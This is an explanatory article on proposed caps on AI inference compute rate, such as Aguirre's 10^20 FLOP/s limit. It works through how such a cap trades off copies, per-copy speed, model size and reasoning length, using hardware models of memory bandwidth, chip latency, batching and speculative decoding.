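# How a Cap on Inference Compute Rate Trades Off AI Speed, Copies, Model Size and Reasoning Length

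## What is a cap on inference compute rate, and what does it count?

A cap on inference compute rate limits how much arithmetic per second a developer may use to run an AI system. Inference is running a model to answer a question, write a program or carry out some other task. Training happens earlier and sets the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. The usual unit for both is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A training run ends, so its compute can be given as a total in FLOP. Inference continues for as long as people use the model, so the cap limits its rate, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

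Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, proposed such a cap in March 2025. In the chapter *How to not build AGI* of *Keep the Future Human*, he asks governments to impose two hard limits on the AI systems they host: 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind any model output, and 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate of computation. Regulators could adjust both. Developers would also have to report any model that runs at more than 10^18 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the cap. The limits are meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Aguirre concedes that a compute limit, unless it is quite low, probably won't prevent AI powerful enough to do serious damage.

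*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would limit training and hardware instead of capping the rate of inference compute. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and, outside monitored facilities, clusters larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. Scher and colleagues expect that controls on inference would be more invasive.

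### What a token costs

Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. To produce a token, the computer runs a forward pass, which processes the numbers that represent the text through the model's layers and ends with a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of those tokens, adds it to the text and starts the next pass.

Nearly all the arithmetic in a pass consists of multiplying matrices of weights by lists of numbers. Multiplying a matrix with m rows and n columns by a list of n numbers gives m results, each a sum of n products, so it takes mn multiplications and almost as many additions. The matrix has mn weights, so this is about 2 FLOP per weight. Across all layers, a token therefore takes about 2 FLOP for each weight that the pass uses.

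Many large models use only a fraction of their weights on each token. In these "mixture-of-experts" models, a layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. Only the weights in use, called active parameters, count toward the compute per token. A model with a trillion weights, of which 100 billion are active, needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, the same as an ordinary model with 100 billion weights. The trillion-weight model needs far more memory, but a cap on arithmetic doesn't limit memory.

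The rule of 2 FLOP leaves out attention, the step that compares a new token with the earlier ones. Attention adds only a few percent to the compute when the text is short, but this grows as the text gets longer.

Serving a request has two phases. During prefill, the chips process the input, and they can handle thousands of tokens in parallel because all of the input already exists. During decode, they generate the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. The arithmetic per token is about the same in both phases, so reading a page uses about as much of the cap as writing one.

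The phases use the hardware very differently, though. In prefill, a chip fetches each weight from memory once and applies it to thousands of tokens. In decode for a single user, it fetches every active weight to produce one token and spends most of its time waiting for memory. Operators reduce this waiting by batching many users' streams into the same pass, so that one fetch serves them all. This saves memory traffic and money, but each stream still needs its own 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, so batching doesn't reduce the number of operations that count against a cap.

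### The budget

Call one running stream, with its own text, a copy of the model. A copy performs its tokens per second times the FLOP per token. Summing over equal copies gives the budget that a rate cap imposes:

**copies × tokens per second per copy × FLOP per token ≤ cap**

At 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s allows the model with 100 billion active parameters to process a total of 5 × 10^8 tokens per second. That is enough for ten million copies at 50 tokens per second each, several times faster than people read. The same budget would run a million copies at 500 tokens per second, or a million copies of a model ten times larger at 50 tokens per second. The formula would also allow a single copy to run at 500 million tokens per second, but hardware separately limits the speed of each copy, and no machine can run one that fast.

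A second formula follows once the copies have work to finish. If a task takes a certain number of tokens, counting those the model reads and those it writes, then the cost of the task is that number times the FLOP per token, and

**tasks finished per second = cap ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per task)**

at most. Suppose a task takes 10,000 tokens, nearly all of them written. With the same model and cap, the ten million copies finish 50,000 such tasks every second, and each task takes 200 seconds from start to end. Now let the model reason a hundred times longer, for a million tokens. Ignoring the extra cost of attention, which is no longer small at that length, the copies finish 500 tasks per second and each takes about five and a half hours.

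The cap affects the first of those figures but not the second, because the time for one task is its number of tokens divided by the speed of one copy, whatever the total budget. A developer who wants longer reasoning under a rate cap must therefore accept fewer finished tasks, but the cap doesn't forbid any length of reasoning. A developer who cared about only one of the 500 problems could use as many tokens on it as they were willing to wait for.

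### Where the figure of 10^20 comes from

Aguirre doesn't derive this limit. *Keep the Future Human* justifies both caps together on the grounds that total computation is a "very imperfect" proxy for capability and risk, but one that regulators can measure and verify. This is a reason to count FLOP, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be per second or why it should be set at this level.

*Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024), an earlier version of the essay, illustrated the plan with a far lower inference cap of 10 petaFLOP/s, or 10^16 FLOP/s. The origin of that number is fairly clear, because the same text estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to process text as fast as a person. The cap was at the top of that range, enough for about one system running at human speed.

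The 2025 version keeps the estimate and raises the cap ten thousandfold. Between the two versions, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In a note, Aguirre estimates that o3 used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle of the ARC-AGI test, which a competent person solves in 10 to 100 seconds. For o3 to work as fast as that person would take about 10^20 FLOP/s. Aguirre never says that the cap comes from this calculation, but it is the closest thing to a reason in the essay, and it would follow the older cap's logic of holding an AI system to roughly human speed at hard thinking.

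If so, the number appears to rest on an arithmetic error. Aguirre's estimate of human-speed inference starts from 560 teraFLOP (5.6 × 10^14 FLOP) per token for the original GPT-4. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, that would take 280 trillion active parameters, but the essay refers to models with up to trillions of weights. A figure of 560 gigaFLOP would correspond to 280 billion, a believable size, so the unit is probably wrong by a factor of a thousand.

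The error affects how much the cap permits. Aguirre takes 7 tokens per second as the speed of human thought. At that speed, 10^20 FLOP/s runs about 25,000 copies of GPT-4 by the essay's figure and about 25 million by the corrected one. The estimate for o3 may contain the same error, since 10^22 FLOP is enough for 18 million tokens at 560 teraFLOP each, but 50 billion tokens for a model with 100 billion active parameters. This is a guess, because the note doesn't show its working. But a cap meant to hold one system to a human pace could easily be hundreds of times too loose.

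Elsewhere in the essay, Aguirre argues for limiting speed itself. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a chief executive whose whole staff works a hundred times faster than the boss. His table of ways AI could improve itself lists inference rate as the limiting factor for groups of AI systems that take hours or weeks to reorganize how they work together. The comparison is about how fast each worker moves, while the table entry is about how much a whole group gets done. Under the budget formula, a cap on FLOP/s limits only the product of speed, number of copies and model size.

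### Which operations count

A legal cap needs a rule for what each computation counts toward. *Keep the Future Human*'s appendix *Compute accounting technical details* bases its rule on cause and effect. The "compute causal graph" of an output, such as an answer or a piece of code, contains every digital computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different. This includes the model's training and inference, as well as the computation behind any other AI outputs used as inputs. The tracing stops where a human has significantly changed the input. The total computation in the graph is the Output Compute.

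The Inference Compute Rate is the increase in Output Compute from one output to the next, divided by the time between them. Training contributes the same amount to both outputs and cancels out, so the rate includes only the additional arithmetic done per second to produce the new output.

Failed attempts count under this definition. If a system writes a thousand solutions and a checking program keeps the best, all thousand belong to the graph, since any of the losers could have won had it come out differently. Copies that pass messages to one another count together for the same reason. Copies that have nothing to do with one another don't. Someone chatting with one of the ten million copies in the earlier example receives output at 50 tokens per second, which is 10^13 FLOP/s, a ten-millionth of the cap, and the other 9,999,999 conversations are irrelevant to it. (The appendix does put the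 burden of proof on the developer's side: there must be a clear reason to treat a computation as independent.)

The same appendix also offers a shortcut, which equates the Inference Compute Rate of a network doing inference at a steady rate with roughly the total speed of the cluster that runs it. This matches the definition if the whole cluster works on one connected job. But for a cluster that serves millions of unrelated users, the shortcut gives 10^20 FLOP/s and the definition gives 10^13. Under a strict reading of the definition, the cap limits connected work but not the number of unconnected copies, while under the shortcut it limits both. The budget formula applies either way, but "copies" means the copies working together if we use the definition, and every copy on the cluster if we use the shortcut.

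Because of the causal accounting, the cap on total computation also limits inference to some extent. Ten million copies that together run at the full 10^20 FLOP/s and feed one another's work use 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or 116 days. If no human significantly changes the input in that time, their joint output reaches the total cap even without counting training. A lone copy at 10^13 FLOP/s would take about three million years to reach it. So the total cap could in principle halt a very large and very independent group of AIs, but it puts no practical limit on how long one of them may think.

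### Operations performed or capacity installed

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses "compute" to mean both the hardware for building and running AI and the amount of computation that goes into a model. A rate cap can apply to the hardware, by counting the operations chips could perform each second if they were never idle, or to the computation, by counting the operations they actually perform each second.

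Aguirre's plan uses both actual use and capacity. It defines the Inference Compute Rate by the compute a system has used. In the appendix of *Keep the Future Human*, closer supervision applies to any cluster "capable of" 10^18 FLOP/s, whether busy or idle. Aguirre puts that threshold at about 1,000 H100s, which assumes 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, close to its peak for 16-bit numbers. At that rate, the full cap corresponds to 100,000 H100s.

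Chips rarely reach their peak FLOP/s, especially during decode. Suppose that a quarter of the installed FLOP/s does useful arithmetic. If the cap limits installed capacity to 10^20 FLOP/s, the model with 100 billion active parameters can run 2.5 million copies at 50 tokens per second rather than ten million. If the cap instead limits operations performed, the developer can run all ten million copies but needs 400,000 H100s to do so. This fourfold gap depends on utilization. Under a capacity cap, a developer who raises utilization from a quarter to a half doubles the useful compute available while still complying with the cap.

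Capacity is easier to check than operations performed, because inspectors can count chips and look up each chip's peak speed on its data sheet. Measuring operations requires a meter that the owner can't tamper with, so *Keep the Future Human* proposes hardware that runs only while an outside "governor" keeps renewing a license for a set amount of inference. A cap on operations also leaves the owner with idle chips, which the owner could use to exceed the limit.

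Numerical precision complicates both versions. Chips do arithmetic on 8-bit or 4-bit numbers several times faster than on 16-bit ones, and many models run well at these lower precisions. Aguirre suggests 16-bit operations as the standard, with conversion factors for the rest, but also equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. That is 10^16 FLOP/s per chip, which a B200 reaches only at lower precision. If a statute set the cap in FLOP/s without specifying the precision, the limit would be open to dispute by a factor of about four.

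### Per system or per data center

A cap's definition must also specify which operations it adds together, and Aguirre's wording on this varies. *Close the Gates* caps inference "on a given neural network". *Keep the Future Human* caps inference by an AI system made up of connected networks and other software, but a table in its appendix prohibits "any model" that exceeds 10^20 FLOP/s.

These readings give different results once a model is widely used. Suppose the cap is 10^20 FLOP/s and a company runs the same model in ten data centers, with ten million copies in each, all serving separate customers. Each data center performs 10^20 FLOP/s, for a total of 10^21. The company just meets a cap per data center but exceeds a cap per model by a factor of ten. It is far below a cap per system, on the causal definition, because no customer's answer draws on more than 10^13 FLOP/s. If the company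 then sets all hundred million copies to work on one project, the system exceeds its cap tenfold, even though each data center still performs 10^20 FLOP/s.

A cap per site can also be too strict. Twenty unrelated firms that rent space in one building and use 10^19 FLOP/s each would together exceed a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, though each firm uses only a tenth of it.

So the per-system cap addresses Aguirre's concern more directly, although a per-site cap is easier to inspect. As a first approximation to the per-system cap, *Close the Gates* suggests limiting how many chips can exchange data at high bandwidth. This is a sensible way to hold back training, which depends on very fast links between chips, but it is weaker against a group of AI agents, which can cooperate by exchanging text over an ordinary internet connection. The essay's more precise alternative is a compulsory pause between one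 computation and the next whenever the work leading up to that point exceeds a threshold. This rule would cover causally linked computations wherever the chips were, but somebody would have to trace those links across every site and company involved.

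## Why can one agent run fast while using little of the cap?

The budget formula would let a single copy write 500 million tokens per second, but real copies write only tens or hundreds because moving data takes time. Chips have to fetch the weights from memory for every token and pass partial results to one another. The cap limits arithmetic but not data movement, so a developer can make one copy very fast while using little of the cap.

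### Reading the weights

An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but it can read only 3.3 × 10^12 bytes per second from its memory. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, uses all of its 70 billion weights for every token. At two bytes per weight, the weights fill 140 gigabytes. An H100 has room for only 80, but if one chip could hold them all, it would need 42 milliseconds per token to read the weights and 0.14 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. The chip would generate about 24 tokens per second, with its arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time.

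Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, builds a model of serving speed on this comparison. For a single chip and a short text,

**time per token = the larger of (bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 FLOP × parameters × batch size ÷ FLOP/s of the chip)**

The formula takes the larger of the two because a chip can read and calculate at the same time. Each reading of the weights serves every stream in the batch, so on an H100 the arithmetic doesn't take longer than the reading until about 300 streams share a pass. A chip with ten times the FLOP/s and the same memory would run a single stream no faster.

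### Waiting for other chips

An operator can shorten the reading time by spreading the weights over many chips, each of which reads only its own share. With 26 chips, the reading time falls from 42 milliseconds to 1.6. But each chip then holds a tile of each matrix, so it can compute only part of each sum. The chips have to exchange these partial sums and add them up before the next multiplication can start.

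Erdil counts four such exchanges in every layer of a standard model, two in the attention step and two in the block that follows it. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so each token requires 320 exchanges, one after another. Each message is tiny, so the time goes to latency, the delay before a message arrives.

In the simplest version of the model, a message takes one microsecond to hop from one chip to its neighbor, and the chips that share a sum form a ring. The partial sums go round the ring once to be added and a second time so that every chip gets the result. With R chips in the ring, this takes 2(R − 1) hops. If the operator cuts the matrices along both their rows and their columns, R is roughly the square root of N, the total number of chips. The time per token is then

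**2a(√N − 1) + m/N**

where m is the time one chip would need to read all the weights, and a is the number of layers times the exchanges per layer times the delay of one hop. For Llama 3 70B, m is 42 milliseconds and a is 0.32 milliseconds.

More chips shrink the second term and enlarge the first, so there is a best number of chips even for an operator who doesn't care about cost. With 8 chips, the formula gives about 155 tokens per second. With 26 it gives 234, and with 104 the speed falls back to about 159. (At that size, an operator would link the chips in a tree instead of a ring, which would soften the fall.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the optimum at N = (m/a)^(2/3), and the time per token there is

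**minimum time per token = 3 × a^(2/3) × m^(1/3) − 2a**

This formula doesn't include the chips' FLOP/s because it assumes the batch is small enough that the arithmetic takes no longer than the reading, which is easy to arrange.

The table gives Erdil's predicted maximum speeds on H100s. The last column is each speed multiplied by 2 FLOP per parameter, which gives the arithmetic one stream performs.

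| Model | Maximum tokens per second | H100s needed | FLOP/s performed by one stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 966 | 11 | 1.5 × 10^13 |
| Llama 3 70B | 234 | 26 | 3.3 × 10^13 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 148 | 42 | 5.2 × 10^13 |
| PaLM-540B | 86 | 79 | 9.3 × 10^13 |

Every one of these streams, at the highest speed the model allows, uses less than a millionth of a 10^20 cap.

### Larger models are slower

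For a large model, the "− 2a" in the formula has little effect, and the minimum time per token grows with the two-thirds power of the number of layers and the one-third power of the number of parameters. Developers make bigger models both wider and deeper, and in one family of models the number of layers grew roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters. At that rate, the minimum time per token grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, because 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 = 1/2. A dense model (one that uses all its weights on each token) with a hundred times as many parameters therefore takes about ten times as long per token.

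The square root rule fits the measurements better than its crude derivation would lead one to expect. Google's best times for its PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Scaling up the smallest model's time by the rule gives 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. Erdil also starts from the 400 tokens per second that Llama 3 8B reached on Nvidia hardware in 2024 and predicts 135 for a 70-billion-parameter model and 56 for one with 405 billion, in line with what the leading providers achieved. Erdil warns against reading too much into the agreement, since the simple model leaves out several effects that seem to cancel.

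Under the square root rule, a model a hundred times larger needs a hundred times the FLOP per token but writes a tenth as many tokens per second, so one stream at top speed uses only about ten times the FLOP/s. A single stream's share of a rate cap therefore grows more slowly than the size of the model.

Erdil's fuller model adds the fixed start-up delay of each exchange, the limited bandwidth of the links and the gap between advertised and sustained performance. It gives Llama 3 70B a maximum of 189 tokens per second on 24 H100s. That is lower than the earlier figure of 234, even though this calculation also assumes two speed-ups, 8-bit weights and speculative decoding (explained below). The maximum is 122 for the dense Llama 3.1 405B and 215 for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 has more weights in total, but it is faster because it is a mixture-of-experts model with only 37 billion active weights,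 and a lone stream needs to read only the experts it uses.

In the simple formula, doubling the memory bandwidth cuts the time per token by about 20%, while halving the delay of a hop cuts it by 37%. Groq's chips keep the weights in very fast on-chip memory and read up to 80 terabytes per second, 24 times as fast as an H100. Speed in the formula grows with the cube root of bandwidth, so this alone would make Groq about 2.9 times as fast. Erdil reports that Groq was two to three times faster than the best provider on Nvidia hardware.

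For Llama 3 70B, the fuller model gives maximum speeds of 105, 132 and 152 tokens per second on three generations of Nvidia chips, the V100, A100 and H100. Peak 16-bit arithmetic speed rose about eightfold from the V100 to the H100, while the maximum speed of a single stream rose by less than half. It matters more for regulation that a developer can speed up every copy by buying faster links or rewriting the communication software, without adding any FLOP/s that count toward the cap.

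### Trading copies for speed

Erdil was partly replying to a more optimistic argument from 2022, in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt worked out that an operator could keep increasing speed by leaving more and more of the arithmetic capacity unused.

A chip's share of a matrix multiplication can be pictured as a three-dimensional block whose sides are the rows of its tile, the columns of its tile, and the streams in the batch. The arithmetic is proportional to the block's volume. The data the chip has to move is proportional to the area of the block's faces, since the weights fill the face of rows by columns and the inputs and outputs fill the other two. If every side shrinks by a factor of k, each chip has k³ times less arithmetic to do but only k² times less data to move. If moving data and doing arithmetic took equally long before, moving data now takes longer, so the chip finishes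 in 1/k² of the time while using 1/k of its arithmetic capacity.

With smaller tiles, k² times as many chips have to share each matrix, and each such group serves a batch k times smaller. A fixed stock of chips therefore runs 1/k³ as many copies, each k² times faster, and total throughput falls by a factor of k. With k = 2, an eighth of the copies run at four times the speed, so throughput halves. With k = 5, 1/125 of the copies run at 25 times the speed, so throughput falls to a fifth.

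According to Erdil, the rule leaves out latency, which limits how fast a single copy can run. A smaller tile takes less time to read, but shortening a message doesn't reduce its latency. And when k² times as many chips share a matrix, each ring becomes k times longer. This is why going from 26 chips to 104 slowed Llama 3 70B down. Reading time fell from 1.6 milliseconds to 0.4, but the time spent on exchanges rose from 2.6 milliseconds to 5.9.

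Changing the shape of the network doesn't remove the problem. In the fuller model, just starting an exchange with Nvidia's standard communication software takes 6.8 microseconds. An AI model with 80 layers needs 320 exchanges per pass, which takes 2.2 milliseconds, so it couldn't exceed about 460 passes per second on any number of chips.

The rule is still useful for moderate gains. The square root rule puts the maximum speed of a dense 100-billion-parameter model on H100s at a little under 200 tokens per second, so an operator who starts from 50 could reach about k = 2. A k of 5 would need hardware with much lower latency.

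### How the two kinds of cap count a fast copy

Running a copy faster in this way changes how many chips it ties up, but each token still takes 2 FLOP per active parameter. So whether the cap counts installed capacity or operations performed determines how much of it a developer uses by running a copy faster, as well as how convenient the cap is to inspect.

The extreme case is one stream of Llama 3 70B running alone on its 26 H100s. The chips have an installed capacity of 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s but perform only 3.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The stream therefore counts as about 800 times as much compute under a cap on capacity as under a cap on operations.

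Few operators would waste so much capacity. In Erdil's simple model, about 300 streams could share those 26 chips with no loss of speed, and the fastest possible service would cost only three times as much as the arithmetic alone. Erdil calls this unrealistic because partial sums for hundreds of streams take up network bandwidth, so operators who want speed have to batch fewer streams together. A more typical setup in the fuller model runs Llama 3 70B on 13 H100s, serving 136 streams at 83 tokens per second each. It uses about 17% of the arithmetic that the chips could sustain.

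The developer from the earlier example can run 2.5 million copies at 50 tokens per second under a capacity cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. At 200 tokens per second, the tiling rule with k = 2 allows only 312,500 copies, which is one eighth as many, and total throughput falls by half.

A cap on operations is more lenient. It allows ten million copies at 50 tokens per second or 2.5 million at 200, with the same total throughput. The faster speed requires twice as many chips, 800,000 H100s instead of 400,000, because each chip is idle more of the time. The extra chips are expensive, but they don't count toward the cap.

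So a capacity cap discourages running a whole fleet at high speed, but it does little to stop a developer from running just a few fast copies. Even if every stream of Llama 3 70B had 26 H100s to itself, a capacity cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would allow about 3,800 streams, all at top speed.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding, a common technique, does use extra arithmetic to gain speed. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks the whole draft in a single pass, much as it reads an input. One reading of the weights and one series of exchanges can therefore yield several tokens.

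The software checks the drafted tokens in order. Suppose the small model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it probability p. The software accepts the token if p is at least q, and otherwise accepts it with probability p/q. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the small model gave less probability than the large model did. The finished text has exactly the same distribution as text written by the large model alone, so the extra speed doesn't reduce quality.

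If each drafted token has the same chance α of acceptance and the draft is γ tokens long, then the average yield, in Erdil's version, is

**tokens per pass of the large model = (1 − α^γ) ÷ (1 − α)**

Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70% to 90% for pairs of Llama models. At 80%, a draft of five tokens yields 3.36 tokens per pass. Because the large model processes all five drafted tokens, it does about 1.5 times the usual arithmetic per output token. Drafting adds very little to this when an 8-billion-parameter model drafts for one with 405 billion, but it raises the factor to about 1.7 when the large model has 70 billion.

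Making drafts longer soon brings little further gain. At 80% acceptance, ten tokens yield 4.46 per pass for 2.2 times the arithmetic, and no draft can yield more than five.

The speed gain is smaller than the yield because the large model can't start checking until the draft is finished. At the maximum speeds in the table, Llama 3 8B takes about 5 milliseconds to draft five tokens and Llama 3 70B takes about 4 to check them. Together they produce 3.36 tokens in 9.4 milliseconds, or about 355 per second instead of 234. In Erdil's fuller model, the technique doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second and raises the cost per token by only about an eighth.

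As that last comparison shows, the extra arithmetic in speculative decoding costs little money because it runs on units that would otherwise stand idle, but all of it counts toward a cap on operations. Under Aguirre's causal definition, rejected drafts count just as failed attempts do. A developer close to such a cap might therefore reserve speculative decoding for the copies whose speed matters most. A single stream still uses very little of the cap. Llama 3 70B at 355 tokens per second performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, including drafting.

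### Fast service in 2026

Developers now sell speed as a separate product. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation, an option on some Claude models generates up to 2.5 times the output tokens per second by running the same model in "a faster inference configuration", with no change in its abilities. The option mainly increases output speed rather than shortening the wait for the first token. We would expect this from Erdil's account, because reading the input already keeps the arithmetic units busy and leaves less idle time to recover. Anthropic recommends the mode for interactive work such as live debugging, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks.

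OpenAI has a similar tier. According to *Fast mode for API Customers*, it runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times faster than standard, and OpenAI guarantees enterprise customers more than 80 tokens per second.

A much larger jump came in August 2026. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, as much as 14 times the standard speed, for a select group of customers. The service runs on chips from Cerebras, which makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer instead of cutting the wafer into dozens of chips. Much of the data that would otherwise move between chips stays on one piece of silicon, close to very fast memory. In Erdil's terms, this shortens both the reading time and the delay of a hop. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, puts the service at five times the speed of Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode, which would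 mean about 150 tokens per second for Claude. Cerebras made this comparison itself, but took the other models' speeds from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

Gains of this size don't require wafer-scale chips. By October, OpenAI was selling an Ultrafast version of a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on Nvidia's ordinary Blackwell chips. Harris (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that it runs at up to eight times the standard speed, but gives no figure in tokens per second. OpenAI's engineers credit part of the gain to better inference software, which they wrote with help from the company's own models. Such software can raise serial speed on chips that a regulator has already counted.

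OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists Fast mode at twice the standard price. For GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast costs six times the standard price, or $300 per million output tokens instead of $50. Under the tiling rule, a speedup of k² takes k times the chip time per token, so running eight times faster should need only about 2.8 times the chip time per token.

The price difference doesn't measure wasted capacity, because prices also reflect scarcity and what customers will pay for speed. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for Ultrafast until the end of February 2027 and six times from 1 March, but nobody expects the chips' efficiency to halve on that date. The developers don't publish batch sizes or utilization, so people outside these companies don't know how much capacity a fast token uses in 2026.

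OpenAI doesn't disclose how many active parameters GPT-5.6 Sol has, but if it had 100 billion, one stream at 750 tokens per second would perform 750 × 2 × 10^11 = 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s. That is about a millionth of a 10^20 FLOP/s cap, which would allow about 670,000 such streams. With a trillion active parameters, it would allow about 67,000. If speculative decoding required 1.5 times the arithmetic, either number would fall by a third.

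A speed of 750 tokens per second is more than a hundred times Aguirre's figure for human thought, about the same gap as in the comparison with a chief executive. An agent's whole job doesn't speed up that much, because the agent also waits for tests to run and web pages to load. If it spends half of its time at standard speed waiting, generating tokens 14 times faster makes it finish less than twice as fast. A cap on inference compute doesn't lengthen those waits either.

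Aguirre's older and much stricter cap of 10^16 FLOP/s would still allow 66 streams of the 100-billion-parameter model at 750 tokens per second. To hold one stream to 50 tokens per second by limiting FLOP/s alone, a regulator would have to set the cap at 10^13 FLOP/s, which would leave the developer with only one copy. Even then, the developer could switch to a model one-tenth the size and run it at 500 tokens per second.

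## How many copies can run at once under the cap?

One copy at top speed uses so little of a 10^20 FLOP/s cap that nearly all of it is left for more copies. An operator who runs one copy on a set of chips can usually add hundreds more to the same chips before the arithmetic units are fully used. Until then, the extra copies need no additional chips, so they don't count toward a cap on installed capacity.

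### One reading of the weights for many streams

If 50 streams are waiting for a token, the chip can fetch each block of weights once and multiply it by 50 lists of numbers, one for each stream. This takes 50 times the arithmetic, which the idle units can do, but no extra fetching, so all 50 streams get their next token in the time one would have needed.

Extra streams stop being free when the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching. Suppose a dense model has N weights of p bytes each, and the chip has memory bandwidth B and performs C FLOP/s. Fetching the weights takes pN/B seconds, and the arithmetic for b streams takes 2Nb/C. The two are equal at the critical batch size,

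**b* = pC ÷ 2B**

N cancels, so the critical batch size depends on the chip and the precision of the weights but not on the size of the model. An H100 can perform 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so b* = 2 × 989.5 ÷ (2 × 3.35), or about 295. The earlier figure of 300 streams comes from this calculation.

If an H100 had enough memory to hold Llama 3 70B, it would write 24 tokens per second for one stream. With 295 streams, it would still write 24 per second for each, or about 7,000 in total. With 590 streams, the total would stay at about 7,000, and each stream would slow to 12. Erdil concludes that in this simple setting, an operator with plenty of requests should always run at b* and send any further users to other chips.

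Newer hardware has hardly changed b*. *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, lists Nvidia's B200 at 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second and 8 trillion bytes per second. At half a byte per weight, b* is about 280.

Strictly, b* counts tokens per pass. Speculative decoding puts several tokens per stream into each pass, so it reaches the limit with fewer streams. For OPT-30B (30 billion parameters), *PAPI* (2025) finds that 32 streams are enough once the draft is longer than six tokens, or about 200 tokens per pass. Many providers stay below the limit, which *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) attributes to the response times they promise users.

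In a mixture-of-experts model, the first extra copies add to the weights the chips must fetch, because each new stream will probably use different experts from the streams already running. If each token uses one in s experts, chosen at random, then b streams together need a share of 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses 8 of 384 experts for each token, so s is 48. One stream needs 2% of the experts, 48 streams need 64%, and 200 streams need more than 98%. With 200 or more streams, the chips fetch nearly all of the trillion weights in every pass, while each stream's arithmetic uses only 32 billion of them. This leaves far more unused arithmetic capacity for extra copies than a dense model would.

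### Each stream's own cache

Streams in a batch share the weights, but each has its own text. For every earlier token, the model keeps some results of the attention step in a KV cache (short for "keys" and "values") to avoid recomputing them. It rereads a stream's whole cache to produce each new token in that stream. Batching doesn't reduce this work, as *PAPI* points out, because twice as many streams have twice as much cache to read.

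Llama 3 70B caches about 330 kilobytes per token of text. An H100 takes 0.14 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one stream's next token, and in that time it can read about 470 megabytes, the cache for some 1,400 tokens. If the streams have longer texts than that, each one adds more reading time than arithmetic time, so arithmetic won't be the limit at any batch size. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for this model and finds that it would still hold if the cache were compressed to 2 bits per number. The chip would then do at most 64 operations per byte of cache read, but it needs about 295 to keep its arithmetic units busy.

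Chips used only to generate text would therefore leave much of their arithmetic capacity idle. Operators use this spare capacity for prefill.

### Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 chips

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates how many tokens the world's newest chips could produce. It models reading and writing together. Its example is Kimi K2.6 on an Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips. The rack has a peak of 720 petaFLOP/s (7.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s) on 4-bit numbers and reads 576 terabytes per second from memory. The example assumes each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, a little more than the averages in usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

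At 4 bits each, the trillion weights fill 500 gigabytes, and the rack reads them in 0.87 milliseconds. It does this once per output token, so a 1,000-token reply takes 868 milliseconds of weight reading, no matter how many users share that reading. Each user adds about 0.5 milliseconds to read their KV cache, plus 1 millisecond of arithmetic for the input and 0.5 milliseconds for the output.

The rack can work on new inputs while it waits for the weights, a technique known as chunked prefill, so only the longer of the two times matters:

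**milliseconds to serve b users = the larger of 1.5b (arithmetic) and 869 + 0.5b (moving data)**

These are the results for different numbers of users.

| Users | Output tokens per second, whole rack | Output tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 667,000 | 766 |
| 1,740 | 667,000 | 383 |

Going from 1 user to 870 multiplies total throughput by 580 and slows each user by only a third. Beyond about 870 users, the arithmetic units are fully used, so additional users share the same total throughput. Processing the input takes two thirds of the arithmetic. Epoch finds that without this work, the rack would spend longer moving data than calculating at every batch size.

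The factor of 580 is too high because the simplified formula assumes that even a lone user needs the weights of all the experts for each token. One stream actually needs about 16 gigabytes of weights per token instead of 500, so a lone user would start at a higher speed and the gain from batching would be smaller.

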